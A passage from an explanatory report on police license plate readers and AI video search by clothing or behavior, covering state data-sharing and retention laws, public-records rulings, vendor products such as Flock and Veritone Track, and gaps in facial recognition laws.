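**Illinois.** This search is illegal because the deputy gave immigration enforcement as the reason, and the city may not share data for that purpose. The city could have allowed the search if the deputy had entered "burglary" and the Texas office had signed the required promise.

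**Virginia.** Virginia law doesn't allow the search, for two reasons. Immigration offenses are federal, and Virginia permits criminal searches only for violations of state law or local ordinances. The deputy also has no court order. The second reason is slightly less certain because, as Cline noted, the statute expressly bans sharing with another state's "database" but doesn't expressly ban giving data directly to an outside officer. Still, it allows sharing only with listed recipients, and its definition of a law enforcement agency refers to officers under Virginia law. The commission's proposal for an emergency exception would also make little sense if police could already share freely.

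If the deputy entered "investigation" instead, the result in California would be the same, because the city only has to know where the deputy works. Virginia's police would still need a court order. In Illinois, the search would look legal as long as the Texas office had signed the promise. A ban based on purpose depends on the searcher telling the truth, and officers in the Virginia logs often wrote little even when they had nothing to hide.

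In practice, the settings on all three cities' systems would let the deputy see where the car had been. An illegal search can take seconds, and the officials who might object will find out only if they later read the log.

New Hampshire avoids most of this problem by requiring police to delete records within three minutes, unless, for example, an alert led to an arrest. That is the shortest state limit on retention, and Alabama's five years is the longest, according to Royal Examiner's *License Plate Reader Use Faces New Scrutiny in Virginia*. In New Hampshire, whatever reason the deputy entered, the search would find nothing from ten days ago except records kept under an exception.

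New Hampshire's detectives, however, can't use plate readers to look into most crimes they learn about later. If someone reports a burglary in the morning, the cameras can help find the burglar's car only if it drives past again. Virginia lets police keep the data for 21 days, which gives detectives time to investigate but also gives outsiders more time to search it.

### Who found the illegal searches

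State officials in Illinois found the federal access only after reports of the Texas search prompted them to look. Activists provided the most revealing search records in California, and journalists produced the best early evidence in Virginia. Police departments have also found some problems themselves, as Berkeley's did in its 2025 audit.

Local police may also know little about how outsiders use their data. WHRO (2025) found nearly 3,000 searches related to immigration on Virginia's network over 12 months. The Warren County Sheriff's Office told WHRO that it had shared the data only before the new law took effect. The office does not take part in the federal program that lets local officers enforce immigration law. Chris Kaiser of the ACLU of Virginia said people often assume that departments outside the program play no part in immigration enforcement, but these departments can still supply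 information.

Virginia's law could make future investigations harder because it exempts both plate data and search logs from the state's public records law. WHRO avoided the exemption by using records that someone had obtained from Mecklenburg County and the nonprofit newsroom MuckRock had released. Those records included searches by other agencies. If every department with copies of such records withholds them, the public will have to rely on each department's own summary.

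Flock changed its position as these searches came to light. WHRO (2025) reported in July that Langley, Flock's chief executive, had described cooperation on immigration in a statement as "a local decision" and "not Flock's decision". The company also began to filter out searches whose stated reason mentioned immigration or abortion in states that prohibit such searches, though this works only when officers state the real reason.

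In August 2025 Flock paused its pilot programs with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations. AP's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies* reported that Flock cited confusion and concern about the purpose of the federal investigations. The pause was a more effective safeguard than the filter because it removed the agencies' access whatever reason they gave. But Flock could reverse its decision, and the pause did not stop local officers from running searches for federal agents or cover the Forest Park data on Motorola's system.

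### Are the pictures public records?

In Washington State, a man asked several cities for images from their Flock license plate cameras, and Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley went to court to avoid releasing them. In November 2025, a Skagit County judge ruled that the images were public records, even though Flock, not the cities, stored them, and that the law did not exempt them. Both cities had switched their cameras off by then.

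The ruling let residents see how much the cameras record. But it could also let a stalker find out where someone's car had been because, as with Seattle's street video, people don't normally have to give a reason for their request.

Virginia's exemption prevents this, but it covers too much. It withholds both the pictures, which mostly show what drivers did, and the search logs, which mostly show what police did. As a result, residents can't check whether an officer entered a case number or "123" for a search. A state could keep the pictures secret and still release the logs, with plate numbers and sensitive case details removed.

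Washington's legislature passed a plate reader law of its own in 2026, the one that led Seattle's police to switch off their readers.

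## Searching video by clothing, vehicle or behavior: what facial recognition rules leave out

Washington State has restricted government use of facial recognition since July 2021, and Seattle's camera program bans it. But analysts at Seattle's crime center can still search video for a person in a gray shirt. Facial recognition laws generally apply only to software that analyzes faces, so they don't cover police searches for a person by jacket, bag or car.

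### How the software finds a red jacket

Suppose a witness says that a robber wore a red jacket and a backpack, and a detective wants to find him in the last 24 hours of video. Most of the computing can happen before the detective types anything:

1. The software scans the video and marks every person and vehicle it detects.
2. It links the marks from frame to frame, so that a man walking past counts as one person and not as hundreds of separate pictures.
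3. It records what he looks like. Some programs attach labels such as "male", "red top" and "backpack". Others turn his picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for people who look alike. A program can also do both.
4. It stores the description with the time and the camera.

If the program uses labels, the detective picks them from menus and gets everyone tagged with all of them. Typed search uses a vision-language model, trained on captioned pictures to turn a phrase and a matching picture into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The program converts the detective's words into an embedding and ranks the stored pictures by how close their embeddings are to it. NVIDIA's *How to Perform Multi-Parameter Visual Search Queries Across City Camera Feeds* (2026) describes combining the two methods so that an operator can filter by vehicle type, color and location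 at once.

The program ranks pictures by how closely they match the search. Unless it discards weak matches, a detective looking for someone in a red jacket will get results even if nobody wearing one walked past. This may be why Seattle's test search for a person in gray returned a pigeon.

The software follows the man from one camera to the next by comparing his embedding with those of people on other cameras. It doesn't need his name or a clear view of his face. But it relies heavily on his clothes, so it may lose track of him if he takes off the jacket.

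Software can flag some kinds of behavior with fairly simple rules. Once it has traced someone's path, it can send an alert if the person crosses a line or stays in one area for ten minutes. License plate records allow similar searches without any video, such as for two cars that often travel together.

The software has to index descriptions of everyone who passes in order to find one person later. A law that regulates only searches therefore does not restrict the creation of that index.

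### What companies sell to the police

Flock's typed search tool accepts phrases such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat", according to Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*. It can alert officers when a possible match appears and search cameras that other agencies, campuses and businesses have agreed to share. Flock says the tool does not use facial recognition.

A rival product, Veritone's Track, had 400 customers in May 2025, including police departments and universities, according to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025). Users pick attributes such as body size, hair style and shoes. Futurism reported that one menu lists accessories, including backpacks and hats, and another lists the color, sleeves and type of a person's top. Track then helps the user assemble a timeline of the person's movements across cameras. Police can add body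 camera footage, drone video, YouTube clips and videos from residents.

Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said Track was meant to help find suspects where the law does not let police track faces. Track worked only on recorded video at the time, but Steelberg said a live version was less than a year away.

Searching video by description is older than Track, which the ACLU called the first nonbiometric tracking system it had seen in use at scale in the United States. The ACLU's claim may still be true of systems that follow people across many cameras. New Orleans used BriefCam for years, and The Lens reported that it could search thousands of hours of footage almost instantly for people and vehicles that matched a description. The city says it stopped using BriefCam in late 2019.

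Newer tools can search by behavior instead of by description. WIRED reporters reconstructed part of Flock's police software from the code it sends to officers' browsers. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* summarizes their findings on one tool, which can combine plate records with arrest records, 911 logs and commercial identity databases. Of the ready-made prompts WIRED examined, 19 look for patterns, and 14 of those require no plate, name or physical description. One finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another finds the vehicles most often seen in a neighborhood over two weeks, to locate likely witnesses. The code doesn't show how often officers use the tool.

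Flock also advertises alerts about suspect vehicles that cameras have detected in several states, and a tool that finds vehicles that often appear together. The ACLU objects that this tool tracks people's associations. It could expose a gang of car thieves, but also two people having an affair.

### One search under five rules

The Marshall Project (2025) reported that Track evades most laws on facial recognition because it does not use biometric data. The wording of the laws largely supports this:

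| Law | Key wording | What the search for a man in a red jacket with a backpack requires |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's facial recognition ban (2019) | "identifying or verifying an individual based on an individual's face" | Nothing |
| San Francisco's approval ordinance (2019) | Software that processes visual information about people | Approval of a use policy, but police can start a year before proposing one; no warrant; logging under the policy's terms |
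| Washington's facial recognition statute (2020) | Technology that "analyzes facial features" to identify or track people | Nothing, unless the software also analyzes the man's face |
| Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | A "scan of hand or face geometry", among other identifiers | Nothing |
| New Orleans' ordinance (2020, amended 2022) | "clothing, accessories, vehicle make or model, or any other trait" | Banned |

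**San Francisco.** The city's ordinance (City and County of San Francisco, 2019) requires each use policy to cover how staff may analyze the data and how the department keeps records of use. If the detective searched only the police department's own street cameras, the city could argue that the ordinance did not apply, because voters exempted those cameras in 2024. But the exemption does not mention software that analyzes their footage, so that argument could be challenged.

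Washington's statute is stricter than most where it applies. Police need a warrant to use facial recognition to identify people in real time or track them, except in an emergency or with a court order to find a missing person. They also have to tell criminal defendants before trial that they used it. The law covers tracking someone whose name police don't know, which is close to what clothing searches do, but only if the software tracks that person by face.

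That limit may be unclear, because a picture of a whole person usually includes the face. If a program makes an embedding from such a picture, a defense lawyer could argue that the program analyzes facial features. The vendor could reply that a face a few pixels wide has almost no effect on the embedding. No court appears to have decided this question, and police would probably win unless the lawyer could show how the program works.

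MIT Technology Review reports that Maine and Montana also sharply limit police use of facial recognition and do not allow it on live video. Maryland's 2024 law lists the crimes that police may use facial recognition to investigate. These limits don't apply when a detective searches video by describing a jacket.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act makes private companies get written consent before they collect face scans, and lets people sue for $1,000 or more if they don't. It exempts state and local governments and contractors working for them, so it would not apply even if Chicago's police ran facial recognition. The act also excludes "physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color" from its definition of biometric identifiers, so a shop could run the jacket search without consent too.

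New Orleans's ban on "characteristic tracking" names BriefCam and covers any system "capable of" tracking people or objects by their traits. Officials may not use such software or information derived from it, except for evidence that nobody in the city government generated, asked for or knew was being produced. That exception matters because Project NOLA can track clothing, cars and bikes, as Agaro points out. Officials could legally use a tip they neither requested nor expected, but a detective who emailed Project NOLA to ask for a clothing search would probably break the law.

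The definition of characteristic tracking is so broad that it seems to cover plate readers that also let police search by make and color, even though the council dropped a proposed ban on plate readers from the same ordinance.

Council members have twice tried to lift the ban on characteristic tracking. Eugene Green's first proposal in 2022 would have legalized it, but Green removed that provision before the vote, Myers reported in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*. The unsuccessful 2025 proposal to allow live facial recognition would also have authorized characteristic tracking, according to Biometric Update.

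A draft policy from the New Orleans Police Department shows what might replace the ban. As with facial recognition, a detective would need reasonable suspicion, a lieutenant's approval and a log entry, but no warrant. The draft would bar characteristic tracking from relying on "personally identifiable features". That rule would be hard to follow, since the point of the search is to find one particular person. The police can't authorize these searches through a policy unless the council changes the ordinance.

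### New features on old cameras

A camera's abilities depend partly on software that runs elsewhere. If the camera sends its images to the vendor's servers, the vendor can add a search tool there without changing the camera itself, and officers will see the tool the next time they log in. It may also work on footage that the city recorded before anyone had discussed such searches.

Flock Safety (2025) announced its typed search in February 2025 as an improved way to find vehicles across all its plate readers and video cameras. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported that the company said in August it would add more AI to its police products. The new tool lets officers search records and images in ordinary language.

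The distinction between plate readers and video cameras still gives some protection. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that free-form searches for anything in the frame need a full video camera. But the ACLU reports that Flock plans to let police get live video or 15-second clips from its plate readers, and assumes that police will be able to search this video for anything the cameras capture. If so, a council that approved plate readers could end up with cameras that let police search for pedestrians.

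BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* quotes Flock's assurance that its plate reader system "does not recognize faces or identify people". That can be true even though Flock also sells software that detects people on its video cameras. A council member who heard only the assurance might reasonably think that Flock had no people search.

Cities that regulate surveillance technology treat such an update differently:

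| City | If a vendor adds clothing search to approved cameras |
|---|---|
| Austin | The council must approve a new use of existing technology |
| San Francisco | The supervisors must approve a use the policy doesn't specify, but police get a year first |
| Anchorage | The Assembly must approve a contract that materially expands surveillance capability, which may not cover an update under an old contract |
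| San Diego | Departments should report the update, but the ordinance exempts software that analyzes data from approved technology |
| New York City | The police must publish an addendum; no vote |

These rules work only if someone notices the update and decides it counts as a new use. A police department may believe in good faith that typed search is just a better version of the search box it already had. San Francisco at least requires its technology committee to publish every six months the number of technologies police are using without an approved policy under the one-year rule, and the supervisors could ask which technologies those are.

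San Francisco also has a procedure for equipment with built-in facial recognition. Before buying it, a department must state in writing that it is not buying the product for that feature and that the product is unavailable without it. The department must also certify each year that it is following the rules. In August 2026 Dallas police were buying AI cameras with facial recognition built in. Wood (2026), in *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*, reported that the department did not plan to use the feature. The cameras can also detect crowds, and a commitment not to use facial recognition does not limit that use.

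### How often the searches are wrong

No city appears to have published a systematic test of how accurate these searches are on footage from its own cameras. The National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests facial recognition products, but there seems to be no comparable public test of the clothing searches that police buy.

Academic results are a limited guide to how well these searches work on a city's cameras. On Market-1501, a benchmark that researchers made from the footage of six cameras at a Chinese university, good programs rank another picture of the right person first about 95% of the time. They usually do much worse on cameras they were not trained for, or when people change clothes. A city whose cameras hang high above badly lit streets should expect a lower rate.

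Even software that made no mistakes would return mostly the wrong people. If a city's cameras record 20,000 men in a day and one in 400 has a red jacket and a backpack, a search for that description should return 50 men, at most one of whom is the robber. A detective who doesn't understand this may treat the first plausible man as a suspect, when the results are only a list to check. Something similar happened in San Diego with Hugo Parra and the Alfa Romeo.

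The software can also miss the right person or vehicle, which is harder to notice. Flock quotes an operator in Elk Grove, California, who used to look through as many as 6,000 hits for the right car and now gets three with one click. This saves time, but if the software leaves out the right car, the operator won't see it. TechRadar reports that Flock's screens display warnings about AI mistakes but give officers no real way to judge how inaccurate the results are.

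Race could affect the errors too. Veritone told MIT Technology Review that Track uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users can't search by it. Without a test, no one can know whether Track confuses people of some races more often than others.

### Searches by race and politics

Police have used Flock at least hundreds of times to look for people by description, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. Most of its examples are ordinary, such as "person on skateboard". But some searches mentioned a person's race or signs of their political affiliation, and some covered many hundreds of cameras.

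Witnesses often include race in a description, so a search that mentions it is not necessarily misuse. Searching for people with political signs is more worrying, because it could let police find protesters without using facial recognition. Judging whether any of these searches were improper would require knowing the cases behind them as well as the search terms.

TechRadar reports that Flock's software blocks some terms related to race, ethnicity and religion. Either the company added the blocks after the searches that 404 Media found, or officers can get around them with other words. Proxies for these traits, such as a headscarf or a football shirt, would also be hard to filter.

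Flock says it records every query, so its customers can audit these searches even where no law requires a log. Seattle's auditors found AI searches in Axon's system that left no log. Unless a city requires logging in its policy or contract, whether anyone can check these searches depends on how the vendor designed its system.

### Is it only a faster way to watch?

Police and vendors argue that officers could always have watched the same video and looked for a red jacket. In their view, the footage is lawful, the description comes from a witness and the software only saves time. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, calls Track a "culling tool" that finds the important parts of a video. Steelberg hopes Track could also help innocent people by showing that a suspect was somewhere else.

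That argument is convincing for a single shop's camera. An officer could watch the hour of footage around a robbery, and software that cuts the viewing time to two minutes does little more than reduce overtime.

It is much weaker for a whole city. Four hundred cameras record 9,600 hours of video in a day. An officer watching at eight times normal speed would need 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, to watch it all. No department would do that to find one robber, let alone someone who had attended a protest. Nathan Wessler of the ACLU told MIT Technology Review that such software amounts to "creating a capability that no cop ever had before". Justice Alito made much the same point about GPS tracking in *Jones*.

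Wessler also argues that tracking people by their clothes can come close to facial recognition. Software can match someone from day to day if they wear the same coat, boots and backpack all winter. This works less well in summer or for people in uniform, and a face is still better for identifying a stranger. But police can learn where someone goes without knowing their name, and the footage may show where they live.

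A rule about what police do with footage would avoid arguments over which body part the software analyzed. For example, the warrant rule that Seattle's mayor declined to adopt would have covered tracking a person by jacket as well as by face. Seattle's police consider such tracking cumbersome, but Track's timelines automate much of the work.
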